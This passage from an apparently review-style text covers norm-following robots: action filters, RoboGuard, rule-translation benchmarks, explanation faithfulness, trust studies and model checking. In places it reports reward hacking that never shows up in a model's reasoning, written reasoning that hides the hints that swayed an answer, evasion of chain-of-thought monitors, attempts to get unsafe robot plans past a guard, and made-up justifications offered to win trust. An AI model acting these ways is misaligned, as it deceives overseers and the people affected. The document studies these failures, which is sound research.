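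A contrary-to-duty obligation can make the violation count better at distinguishing between options. Neufeld and colleagues added the norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. In one situation where every option risked eating a ghost, the filter then recommended only stopping, because moving would have broken two norms instead of one.

### Fewer violations now, more later

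The filter considers only the norms that an action would break immediately. Eating a power pellet breaks none, so the filter allows it even when a ghost is approaching from each side. Both ghosts then become scared, and Pac-Man is trapped between them, where any move, or even standing still, could result in eating one. Neufeld and colleagues proved that Pac-Man has no permitted action only when he is caught between two ghosts or blocked in a dead end by one. Nearly all the violations they examined happened when he was caught between two ghosts.

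The same thing could happen in a nursing home if a resident about to undress for a wash asked the robot to open the curtains and then fetch towels from another floor.

| Action now | Norms broken now | Norms broken five minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| Open the curtains | None | Privacy, and the duty to close them again at once |
| Refuse | Following requests | None |

The filter rules out refusing to open the curtains, because opening them breaks no norm at the time. The robot is then on another floor when the resident undresses, and it breaks two norms instead of one.

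A designer can add norms that keep the robot out of such situations, as Neufeld and colleagues did when they banned power pellets. The ban ended the violations, but Pac-Man won only 13.9% of his games, even though he can win without power pellets. One reason is that the learned policy did not take the ban into account. It kept giving the top rank to a move that the filter had removed, and the move ranked second was sometimes to stop. Pac-Man could then stand next to a forbidden pellet until a ghost ate him. Similarly, a care robot might wait at a forbidden door instead of looking for another route.

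The problem is partly unavoidable. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof by Governatori and Rotolo that an agent can sometimes comply only by preventing a situation from arising, even if that means giving up its goal. To do this, a filter has to look ahead. Some researchers compute such a filter, usually called a shield, before the agent starts work. They write the norms in temporal logic and use a model of the environment to exclude actions that lead to an unsafe state. This gives a stronger guarantee, but only if the model includes everything people might do, such as undressing after the curtains are open. The filter by Neufeld and colleagues needs no such model. They also argue that temporal logic is poorly suited to contrary-to-duty obligations.

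Filtering can also interfere with learning. In one variant, Pac-Man was allowed to eat any ghost for the rest of the game after its first violation. It broke the ban in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts in total, compared with about 43 ghosts under the ordinary ban. Neufeld and colleagues think the player learned from the extra points to get into situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. They suggest withholding any reward that results from a violation, which would combine the filter with changes to training.

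### Formulas for each scene

A programmer can define every way of eating a ghost in Pac-Man beforehand, but nobody can list all the doors, objects and people that a rule such as "respect people's privacy" will apply to in a real building. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a two-stage system that uses a language model to identify them.

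In the first stage, the language model receives a few general rules, a list of the robot's commands and a map of what the robot has detected so far. It reasons through the rules one by one and writes a temporal-logic formula for each. In a nursing home, it might turn a privacy rule into "always not open(curtains_4)" because the resident in room 4 is undressed.

In the second stage, a conventional program joins the formulas with "and" and turns the result into an automaton, which is a set of states with a table that gives the next state for each action in a plan. The program runs the planner's proposed plan through the automaton. If the run ends in an accepting state, the plan satisfies the formulas and the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, the program replaces the plan with one that does satisfy them.

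Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always produces a safe plan, whatever the planner proposed. "Safe" means that the plan satisfies the formulas from the first stage. If the language model mistakenly writes "curtains_5" when translating a rule about the curtains in room 4, the theorem still holds, but the robot can open those curtains. The researchers acknowledge that the design moves the risk from the planner to the translation.

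In worst-case tests, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92% to below 3%, without preventing any of the safe tasks. The remaining failures came from missing or inadequate formulas. Some scenes, for example, required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, 4.3% of attempts to produce unsafe behaviour succeeded when the model reasoned before writing the formulas, compared with 12.8% when it had to write them directly.

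The language model that writes the formulas never receives the user's messages, so a visitor's arguments cannot change the rules it writes. The resident's nephew might get the planner to propose a forbidden plan, but the formula would still block it. This separation can also work against the resident. If she says that she knows who can see in and doesn't mind, the formula stays the same unless someone adds her consent to the map.

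The formulas are also limited by what the map contains. In one trial on a wheeled robot, the map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard produced no rule about them until the robot had detected someone. The formulas are about commands, so they can fail to cover what happens while the robot carries one out. For example, a ban on "go to the bathroom" does not by itself stop the robot from driving through the bathroom on its way to somewhere else.

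People can avoid the risk of a bad translation by writing the constraints themselves. Ravichandran and colleagues list Safety Chip, a 2024 method by Yang and colleagues for robots controlled by language models, among those that typically require hand-written constraints. A nurse and an engineer can check the list of constraints before the robot starts work. But someone has to add a constraint for each new kind of object or room, and a robot in an unfamiliar building may meet hazards that are not on the list.

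### How accurately models translate rules

*DeonticBench* by Dou and colleagues measures how well language models turn rules into programs. Its 6,232 tasks cover US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals. Models either answer directly or write the rules and the facts of the case as a Prolog program, which a solver then runs. The table gives results for two models on the hardest tasks. The models saw worked examples before writing a program. The first two rows show the percentage of correct answers. The last two show macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal importance to "yes" and "no" cases.

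| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | Claude Sonnet 4.5, program | GPT-5.1, direct | GPT-5.1, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 6.2 | 85.8 | 28.4 | 52.3 |
| Amount of tax owed | 41.2 | 21.6 | 15.9 | 33.1 |
| Whether a claim about tax is true | 70.0 | 28.7 | 54.0 | 28.7 |
| Housing law | 32.1 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 46.8 |

Programs helped greatly with baggage fees, where the same policy applies to every passenger and the difficulty is mostly arithmetic. They made both models worse at judging claims about tax. Many of the differences are uncertain, because each set of hard tasks contains only 28 to 80 cases. Without the worked examples, Claude's programs got only 5.7% of the baggage fees right.

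The mistakes also varied by subject. Dou and colleagues examined cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing law, over 93% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations where the models had examples to follow, the most common error was choosing the right rule but entering the wrong facts, such as a person's filing status. A solver cannot detect either mistake, because it correctly derives conclusions from whatever program it receives.

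Some faulty programs fail to run, which leaves the system without an answer. For a robot, having no answer is often better than having a wrong one, because the robot can stop and ask someone. But many of the faulty programs ran without an error message.

A nursing home would probably see better results than these. The tax rules run to about 6,000 words and word fragments, while the curtain rule is a few lines long, and the models tested are about a year old. With short rules, a home might not need a translation, because language models did much better on SNIC once the norms were listed in plain English. Without the translation, though, it would lose the solver's guarantee that the plan satisfies the rules.

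The choice of logic affects the translation too. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) had GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model translate 103 arguments, many about medical ethics, into four logics. In one argument, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. A theorem prover checked whether each conclusion followed from the premises and the model's explanation. If it did not, the model could revise its explanation up to three times.

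GPT-4o with standard deontic logic did best, producing a valid argument in 77.67% of cases, even though this logic turns Jones's broken duty into a contradiction. More sophisticated deontic logics can handle such cases, but the models made more syntax errors in them. First-order logic led to fewer syntax errors but also fewer valid arguments. A designer may therefore have to choose between a logic that fits the norms and one that the model can write reliably. Even a valid argument may be a bad one, because the model can add whatever premise the proof needs, and the prover does not check whether that premise is true.

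Translating rules before the robot starts work leaves time to check them. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) describes a system in which a language model breaks general driving goals into more specific conditions, merges overlapping ones and translates them into logic. Other programs then check each rule's syntax, look for contradictions with existing rules and test whether the rule preserves required safety properties. The system adopts only rules that pass all the checks.

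So far, the researchers have tried this on two driving scenarios. In their example, the model merges "driver maintains control of the vehicle" and "driver is aware of surrounding traffic" into one condition. A driver can meet either without the other, so merging them may change when a rule applies. A consistency check would not reveal this if the new rule contradicted nothing, but a person comparing that rule with the original goal might notice.

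### A separate module for reasons

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design, GRACE, that gives the planner the relevant norms before it plans. A "moral module" uses logic to derive which types of action are permissible. The learned planner then chooses a specific action of a permitted type, and a guard checks the choice before the robot carries it out. With this information, the planner can look for another route from the start, whereas Pac-Man's policy kept preferring a move that the filter had removed.

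The moral module stores reasons instead of fixed rules. Each reason links a fact to a type of action, and some reasons have priority over others. For a care robot, "the resident has asked for something" could be a reason to do as she asks, and "the resident is undressed" a stronger reason to keep her out of view. A human adviser can correct the robot by saying what it did wrong, what it should have done and why. The module then stores that reason. The stored reasons partly record what a rule is for, and the robot can cite them when someone asks it to justify itself.

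Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapy assistant that has a reason to protect sensitive information. A patient reveals that they are in danger and where they are going. The module requires the assistant to protect the location, so the assistant does nothing. The adviser objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk, and the module adds this as a stronger reason. The example shows that people can easily correct such a system, but only after it has made the mistake.

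In a later version of the example, the patient asks the assistant not to intervene. Nobody has ranked the patient's wishes against the duty to report danger, so the module permits both actions and leaves the choice to the learned planner. The planner may base its choice on how each action would affect its own objective. The learned model therefore makes the moral decision in the hardest cases, which the design was meant to prevent. A cautious designer could have the assistant call a person whenever strong reasons conflict and nobody has ranked them.

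The guard has to check whether a specific action belongs to a permitted type. If the planner proposes dialling a number to report the danger, for example, the guard has to check that the number belongs to an emergency service. Other cases are harder, and Jahn and colleagues accept that the check may be only probabilistic. The guarantee therefore depends on the reasons being right, the facts being true and the guard classifying the action correctly. Two early prototypes exist, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, but the researchers are still building the full system and have not yet evaluated it.

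### Errors where the parts meet

The case for combining the two approaches is strongest where mistakes have serious consequences and the rules are already written down. In *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026) make this case for robots in factories, homes and vehicles. They argue that models which turn images and instructions directly into movements offer few ways to state what a robot must not do, or to check afterwards that it complied. They propose that learned models interpret the scene and a symbolic planner check every plan against explicit constraints. Experience would improve both the models and the rules.

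They illustrate the idea with a robot that fastens screws but report no experiments. A vision-language model identifies the screw and estimates its thread size as M3, with a confidence of 0.70. The factory's design files give the hole's thread size and material. The planner uses this information to confirm that the screw fits, choose a screwdriver and look up the maximum torque, 0.6 newton metres. If screws keep going in crooked, the system can propose a lower torque limit, which takes effect only after an expert reviews it. Wickramarachchi and colleagues say that a program can check such plans only against an abstract model and stated assumptions.

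One objection is that every connection between the parts adds its own errors. In the screw example, the planner's answer to whether the screw fits is simply "true", although it depends on an estimate with a confidence of 0.70. The planner can reject uncertain facts, but someone has to choose the confidence threshold. Errors also accumulate as the system interprets the request, reads the scene, translates the rules and recognises the type of action, just as they do across several sensor readings.

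But a filter can also catch the planner's mistakes, so not every error leads to a violation. Suppose that on mornings when a resident is undressed, a learned planner wrongly proposes opening the curtains 20% of the time, and the filter wrongly classifies her as dressed 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the robot exposes her on 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of those mornings. The filter prevents 95% of the violations, but it also sometimes stops the robot from opening the curtains for residents who are dressed.

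That benefit shrinks if the planner and the filter share a camera. If one misclassifies the towel as a dress, the other may too, and the robot could then expose the resident on up to 5% of those mornings. The factory robot has some protection against such shared errors. If the vision model is wrong about the thread, the torque will probably rise too fast when the screw starts to turn, and the robot will stop. A care robot has no equivalent check in a bedroom, so it would need a second source of evidence, such as another camera or asking the resident, before it touched the curtains.

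## Explaining and justifying what the robot did

When a robot refuses a request or breaks a norm, someone will ask why. They may want a causal explanation, which identifies what produced the act, or a justification, which gives reasons why the act was right. Suppose the curtains stayed shut while a resident was undressed, but only because the curtain motor had jammed. The jam explains why the curtains stayed shut, while the resident's privacy is what justifies keeping them shut. Philosophers similarly distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not anyone thought of them, from motivating reasons, which the agent acted on.

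People can justify a robot's behaviour without knowing how the robot works. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) had 498 people each read one of three stories about a robot that deceives someone, then asked how they would justify what it did. In one story, a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease asks a care robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but the robot tells her he will be home soon. Participants generally approved of this lie, and approved least of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest. The researchers hoped to learn from the answers which norms, such as preventing harm, people consider strong enough to override honesty. But the story does not describe the robot's program, so even a very good justification would not show why the robot lied.

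### Why the reasons must be the real ones

In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue that a robot working among people should cite a norm only if that norm helped determine what it did. They think people may ask about the causes, purposes or norms behind a robot's actions. Causes matter because a robot that drops a cup may have lost its grip, or may have let go because it wrongly believed someone had told it to. The two accidents look alike but need different repairs. Purposes help people predict what the robot will do next. Norms can show that an apparent failure was deliberate. For example, a robot with a low battery may seem to have failed to recharge when it is standing still because a child is blocking its charging station.

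Arnold and colleagues object to explanations that someone constructs afterwards to fit the behaviour. They use a well-known example from the philosophy of science, in which you can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, an observer may be able to predict a neural network's choices by assuming that it respects privacy, although no such norm plays any part in the network. They call a robot's explanation "crass and manipulative" if the robot apologises for hurting someone by saying that it was only trying to help, when nothing in its design corresponds to helping.

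A robot can correctly name the norm that caused its action without justifying the action. For example, it might explain faithfully that it opened a resident's curtains because its rules rank daylight above privacy. The resident's daughter can accept this explanation and still object that the ranking is wrong, and the engineer then knows what to change.

People use explanations to decide what to expect from a robot, so the cause of an act matters even when the act was right, though it may hardly matter for judging a single act in the past. If the robot left the curtains shut to protect the resident's privacy, it will open them once she is dressed, but if the motor jammed, they will stay shut. A false but reassuring justification would therefore lead the staff to make a wrong prediction.

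Sometimes a faithful explanation reveals that the robot had no relevant norm. Arnold and colleagues describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that blocked a dropped kerb while waiting at a crossing for the lights to change. A student in a wheelchair needed the dropped kerb to get off the street. The robot was doing what its designers intended, but it had no concept of blocking someone's way. The designers promised to change its map. An apology about respecting pedestrians would have hidden the fact that the robot lacked the norm.

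### A taxi in a hurricane

*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) adds an explanation module to an action filter like the one that stopped Pac-Man from eating ghosts. The module keeps the derivations that the filter uses to rule out actions and turns them into text. It compares what the agent did with what it could have done instead, because people who ask why an agent did something usually have an alternative in mind.

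They tried it on a simulated taxi that earns rewards for delivering passengers. Rain sometimes develops into a hurricane, and the map includes a shelter and a home that may be at risk of flooding. The taxi has four main duties:

- If it has a passenger, it must be at the destination.
- If it is not there yet, it must head towards it.
- In an emergency, it must be at a safe place.
- If it is not there yet, it must head towards one.

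The duties to head somewhere are contrary-to-duty obligations. A taxi that has just picked someone up cannot already be at the destination, so it breaches the first duty from the start. Neufeld and van Berkel assign the first two duties to a value they call Duty, in the sense of doing one's job, and the other two to Safety. Other norms define terms. A hurricane counts as an emergency, the shelter counts as safe, and the home counts as safe if there is no risk of flooding.

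In their example, a passenger asks the taxi to go east towards a hotel, but it goes west. The explanation starts with the facts about each available action. For going west, these include a plain fact (the taxi would be moving towards safety), a fact that depends on a definition (there is an emergency) and an obligation (the taxi must be at a safe place). The software then shows how the norms apply. Rearranged to run from the facts to the verdict, the part about safety is:

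1. There is a hurricane, which counts as an emergency.
2. The taxi must therefore be at a safe place.
3. It is not at one, so it must head towards one.
4. Going west takes it towards the shelter, which counts as heading towards safety.
5. Going west therefore fulfils the duty to head towards safety.

A similar chain begins with the passenger in the taxi and ends with an unfulfilled duty to head for the hotel. Counting violations does not settle the matter, because both directions break three norms:

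| Duty | Going west | Going east |
|---|---|---|
| Be at a safe place | Broken | Broken |
| Head towards safety | Kept | Broken |
| Be at the destination | Broken | Broken |
| Head towards the destination | Broken | Kept |

The module therefore compares the values behind the norms. Going east serves Duty and opposes Safety, while going west does the reverse. Safety ranks above Duty, so the taxi must go west. The module rejects going north for the same reason it rejects going east.

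Neufeld and van Berkel changed the norms to produce this conflict. In the full set, an emergency also permits the taxi not to be at the destination, which cancels its duty to be there and therefore its duty to head there. Going west would then break one norm and going east two, so the taxi would go west without comparing any values. It would take the same route as under the modified norms, but the passenger would receive a different justification, which they could not work out from the route alone. Under the modified norms, the taxi broke a duty to the passenger for the sake of safety, and perhaps owes them an apology or a refund. Under the full set, it had no duty to deliver them during the hurricane.

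The researchers measured how the full set of norms affected the taxi, using an agent trained for two million steps. The figures cover 100 runs, and the last four rows give the average number of violations:

| | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Not at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Not heading towards safety | 6.97 | 0 |
| Not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
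| Not heading towards the destination | 0.39 | 0 |

The taxi always headed for safety when it had to, but it delivered far fewer passengers. Neufeld and van Berkel explain that the taxi sometimes waited so long at a safe place that the run ended before it could pick up or drop off its passenger. A real passenger might prefer a long wait in a shelter to a drive through a hurricane, so some of the lost deliveries are an intended result of the norms. Total violations fell only from about 20 to 14 per run, partly because the taxi was away from its destination for longer. These figures measure the filter's effect on driving, and nobody tested whether passengers understood the explanations.

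The explanations also cover only one step at a time. An agent trained with penalties may learn to break a norm now to avoid more violations later. For example, a care robot might refuse to open the curtains for a dressed resident because she is about to undress for a wash. An explanation of that single step would show that the robot broke a duty but not why. Neufeld and van Berkel leave explanations of such long-term choices to future work, and suggest comparing the expected number of violations over time under different courses of action.

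The wording needs maintenance as well. A person writes a sentence for each rule, and the software arranges these sentences to match the derivation. If an engineer later changes a rule but forgets to update its sentence, the taxi will reason correctly but give the passenger a false account.

### Comparing the plan with an alternative

A robot can explain a whole plan by comparing it with another plan. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot whose owner has sent it to buy a pair of glasses and a watch, with enough money for only one. The robot has two rules in temporal logic: it must never leave the shop with something it has not bought, and it must leave with as many of the items as possible. The rule against stealing has strict priority. The robot buys the glasses and leaves.

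A user can then ask why any statement about the robot's behaviour is true. The program answers in three stages:

1. It checks whether the statement is true. If someone asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
2. If the statement is true, the program checks whether any possible plan would have made it false. If there is none, the robot replies that the alternative was impossible.
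3. Otherwise, the program takes all the plans that would have made the statement false, finds the one that breaks the rules least, and compares it with what the robot did.

Suppose the owner asks why the robot did not leave the shop with everything. The relevant plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Items stolen | Items not brought home |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
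| Buy the watch and leave with both | 1 | 0 |

The robot answers that it could have left with everything, but that this would have broken more important rules. If the owner asks for details, the robot describes the third plan, in which it would have stolen the glasses, and says that stealing them is worse than leaving without the watch.

If the owner asks why it bought the glasses, the robot replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules. The first two plans are equally good, so no norm favoured buying the glasses, and the robot does not make up a reason, though a human shopper might well have.

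The explanation is faithful because it compares violations in the same way the planner did when choosing the plan. The program constructs the alternative only after someone asks, so the explanation is not a step-by-step record of the planning. The method also assumes that every action has exactly one result, which the robot knows. In a nursing home, the result of opening the curtains depends on whether the resident undresses, so there may be many possible outcomes to compare. Some answers are also unhelpful. The robot can reply that buying everything was impossible, but it cannot explain that it didn't have enough money.

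A companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), describes a robot whose norms people can change by talking to it. "You must not leave the store" adds a norm, and "You may leave the store" removes it. People can also ask what the robot would have done under different norms. If the owner asks it to suppose that it didn't have to bring everything home, it replies that it would have left the shop. Staff in a nursing home could use such questions to predict the effect of a new rule before adopting it.

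These conversations can also mix explanations of the robot's actions with judgements of them. After the owner forbids the robot to leave the shop, the robot lists that rule among those it has broken, although the rule did not exist when it left. The robot is judging its past behaviour by present norms, which does not explain why it left. The system also accepts new norms from anyone and gives them priority over old ones. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users remove norms and making some moral norms impossible to remove.

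In both papers, the software handles only a small part of temporal logic in conversation. Each rule can require something to hold always or eventually, but it cannot combine several statements about time. A norm that requires one thing until another happens would need a different wording or an extension of the software.

### Testing whether stated reasoning is faithful

A language model can answer all these questions fluently without comparing any plans or consulting a list of norms. To find out whether its answers are faithful, researchers change an input that affects its decision and check whether the explanation mentions it. In the nursing home, such a test might run like this:

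1. Give the robot a scene in which it decides to keep the curtains closed.
2. Repeat the scene with one irrelevant addition, such as a note that the previous shift opened them.
3. Run both versions several times, to rule out a random change. If the robot now usually opens the curtains, the note made the difference.
4. Read the robot's explanation. If it mentions only daylight and the resident's wishes, it leaves out what changed the decision.

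In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. Others implied that the model had obtained the answer improperly. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the reasoning it wrote before answering acknowledged the hint. Claude's did in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%. Both models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so the detail in an explanation is not evidence of its honesty.

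Researchers also trained models on tasks whose flawed scoring rewarded certain wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks, the exploit appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. This is worrying for robots that learn from rewards, because a robot could learn to score well by violating a norm without the violation ever appearing in its reasoning.

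Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The test also detects only influences that the tester thought of adding, and a failure does not show that the stated reasons had no effect. Privacy may have influenced the robot's decision even if the note about the previous shift changed the outcome.

A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to complete the task. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that when a task was too hard to complete without written reasoning, models had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read it. A robot may need written steps to plan a route through several rooms. Deciding what to do about one pair of curtains is much simpler, so the model could choose an answer first and then write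 reasons to fit it.

In two 2026 studies, *Consistency Is Not Validity* and one by Wasson and colleagues, reordering the options was enough to change models' moral verdicts. The moral considerations are the same in either order, so they cannot explain the change. If a model justified both verdicts in purely moral terms, at least one of its explanations would leave out a cause. Neither study checked the models' explanations for such omissions, but doing so would be easy and would complete a test of whether the explanations are faithful.

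Chang and colleagues tested models on a robot arm in 2026. The models sometimes mentioned a danger in their comments and went ahead anyway, so a supervisor who read the comments would have had some warning. But the researchers did not alter the scenes to test whether the comments named the real causes of the models' choices.

Changing the image a planner receives can test its explanation of what it did. One model tested by Merler and colleagues did just as well with a blank image. If a planner does that, there is good reason to doubt a report that it acted on what it saw in the room.

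### How people respond to a robot's reasons

Kasenberg and colleagues tested their explanations on 89 people, who each read five short dialogues with the shopping robot. One group read the full explanations in ordinary English. A second group read the same explanations, but with the rules translated almost literally from formulas, such as "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing". A third group read only brief statements, for example that the alternative would have broken more important rules.

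People who read the full English version gave the highest ratings for understanding both what the robot meant and how it made decisions. They also trusted the robot more than people who read the formulas did. Their trust did not differ significantly from that of people who read the brief statements (p = 0.060), although the paper concludes that its hypothesis about trust was confirmed. The participants rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they could predict what the robot would do next.

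An honest explanation can also reduce trust. In an experiment by Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, 44 students carried out simulated military missions with a virtual partner who guided them past explosives. Half had a robot as their partner and half a human soldier. During each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead. The partner later blamed a weak sensor in one mission, and in the other said that it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger because they were losing time. The students rated the partner from 1 to 5 on its ability, its benevolence (concern for their interests) and its integrity:

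| Partner's explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak sensor | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Deliberate choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Deliberate choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Deliberate choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

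Blaming the sensor improved the ratings for ability, integrity and benevolence. Admitting to having made a choice improved the rating for ability, left integrity about the same and lowered benevolence further. The pattern was the same for the robot and the human. The comparison is imperfect because the partner who blamed the sensor also admitted failing to give correct advice, which may have sounded like an apology. The students liked the partner less when it had made a choice, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

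The lower rating for benevolence may have been reasonable. The students had learned that their partner would risk their safety to save time, which is useful to know before the next mission. Kox and colleagues similarly argue that the aim should be trust that matches a partner's real qualities, rather than as much trust as possible.

Other research is more encouraging about robots that defend a deliberate choice. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 people in total. After a robot had broken one norm to uphold another, justifications reduced disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations did, even when people disagreed with the robot's decision. The justifications identified the norms and values that the action had upheld. By contrast, the partner in the experiment by Kox and colleagues had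 put the listener in danger and mentioned only the need to save time, which may be why its explanation did so little good.

Explanations may also take time to work. In the firefighting game of *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot teammate declined to give a player immediate help, and its explanation helped trust recover as the game went on. A longer experiment would be needed to show whether players who received no explanation would eventually have regained their trust too.

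These results don't show that people can recognise a true explanation. In the military game, an experimenter in the next room controlled the partner, and the researchers had scripted both of its explanations, a weak sensor and a reason to hurry. Both were false, yet the students' trust still rose when the partner blamed its sensor. A company that trained a robot to maximise trust ratings might therefore teach it to report technical faults whenever it had deliberately put someone at risk. A persuasive justification for something the robot never considered could be even harder to detect.

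### What a logical trace leaves out

A logic-based robot can avoid inventing reasons, but one weakness of its records is their length. Even the shortened account of the taxi's decision takes more than ten lines to cover a single move, and a robot with hundreds of rules could produce pages. Arnold and colleagues point out that a hospital robot in a corridor may only need to tell people which floor its delivery is for. They also ask how explanations should work for people with dementia. Kasenberg and colleagues' method helps because it starts with one sentence and gives details only when someone asks.

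But shortening an explanation can make it misleading. Suppose the robot must keep a sick resident's curtains closed under two norms, one protecting her privacy and one keeping her room dark. If the robot mentions only privacy, her daughter may put a dressing gown on her and expect the robot to open the curtains. The robot would have to say that either norm alone was enough, or at least check whether it would have decided differently without the norm it mentioned.

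Any sensor error also carries over into the trace. If the taxi had mistaken heavy rain for a hurricane, the passenger would receive a convincing justification for an unnecessary detour. Storing the image and the sensor's confidence with each fact would let an investigator check it, but would not help the passenger much at the time unless the robot also said it might be wrong.

In a combined system, the trace does not cover the learned part. It can show why a filter removed some actions, but not why the planner chose one of those that remained. The taxi's explanation was complete only because going west was the only option left. When a language model writes the formulas, as in RoboGuard, an investigator may be able to see from the trace that a formula names the wrong room, but not why the model wrote it that way.

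Suppose the daughter asks why the robot left her mother sitting undressed for an hour when it could have fetched a dressing gown. The filter allowed both waiting and fetching the gown, and the learned planner chose to wait. The robot can truthfully report that no norm required it to wait. It could also ask the language model for a reason, but it should then tell her that the answer is the model's own account, which nobody has checked.

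## Checking the robot before and after it is put to use

An explanation usually comes too late to help the resident it concerns. Before a nursing home lets a robot handle the curtains, it can look for faults in the rules, in the design that implements them and in the robot's behaviour. A program can check the logic-based parts in every possible case, at least in a simplified model, but the home has to rely mainly on trials for the learned parts.

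### Listing every state

In model checking, a program works out every state a system can reach and looks for one that violates a stated requirement. Suppose a model of a bedroom records only whether the resident is dressed and whether the curtains are open. The robot opens the curtains on request if she is dressed, and otherwise refuses.

| State | Resident | Curtains | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
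| 1 | Dressed | Closed | The robot opens the curtains (2), or she undresses (3) |
| 2 | Dressed | Open | She undresses (4) |
| 3 | Undressed | Closed | She dresses (1) |
| 4 | Undressed | Open | She dresses (2) |

The checker starts in state 1 and follows every arrow until it finds no new states. One requirement might be that the robot never opens the curtains on an undressed resident, which holds because the curtains open only in the step from 1 to 2, when she is dressed. Another might be that nobody in the street ever sees her undressed. The checker finds that this fails and prints the counterexample 1, 2, 4, in which the robot opens the curtains and she then undresses.

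An engineer could respond by adding a rule that the robot must close the curtains if she undresses. State 4 would still be reachable, but the checker could prove that it never lasts longer than one step. The proof assumes that the robot is always close enough to act at once. The model also contains no visitors, jammed motors or false readings, so the proof does not cover them.

### What researchers have proved about robots

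In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues checked a program that controls a simulated unmanned aircraft. The program normally follows the rules of the air. When its regular plans fail, it gets others from a planner, each labelled with the norms it might violate, and picks the one with the least serious violations. In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head on. The rules require a turn to the right, but the other aircraft keeps coming, so the program turns its aircraft left. If that fails too, it returns the aircraft to base.

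The checker explored every order in which these plans could succeed or fail. There were only 54 states, and each property took 21 to 25 seconds to check. The researchers proved that whenever the program chose a plan that violated a norm, every other plan it had not yet tried violated one at least as serious. The proof takes the planner's labels as given, so if the planner failed to label a route as dangerous, the program could choose that route without contradicting the proof.

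Proving that people will be safe is much harder. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) models a robot that can step into the path of people walking towards a hole. The world is a grid of 25 squares with the hole in the middle. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each of two people has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The checker proved that the robot always reaches its own goal. It could not prove that nobody falls in, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the person who needs help. The researchers did prove the narrower claim that a person does not fall in if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them.

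They also compared the model with earlier experiments in which small wheeled robots played all the parts. In the model, the first person never fell in and the second did in 71.9% of cases, so at least one person always stayed safe and both did about 28% of the time. In the experiments with two "people", the robot rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the model's crude grid, which the robot can cross in one step.

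They then removed the grid and checked the decision-making component alone. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, which makes 65,536 (2¹⁶) cases. The component never selected an action that it predicted would leave a person in the hole unless it predicted the same of every other action. This result holds in any environment, but it concerns the robot's predictions, which may be wrong.

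In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues used this approach on a humanoid NAO robot. Its rules, a version of Asimov's laws, were to protect people first, then obey orders, then protect itself. A second NAO played a person walking towards a dangerous object. The first robot simulated the result of each task it might do, and a decision module compared the tasks law by law. The checker supplied every possible result of these comparisons and confirmed that the module always respected the order of the laws. Bremner and colleagues claim that the robot acts for the right reasons, given what it believes, but they accept that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing.

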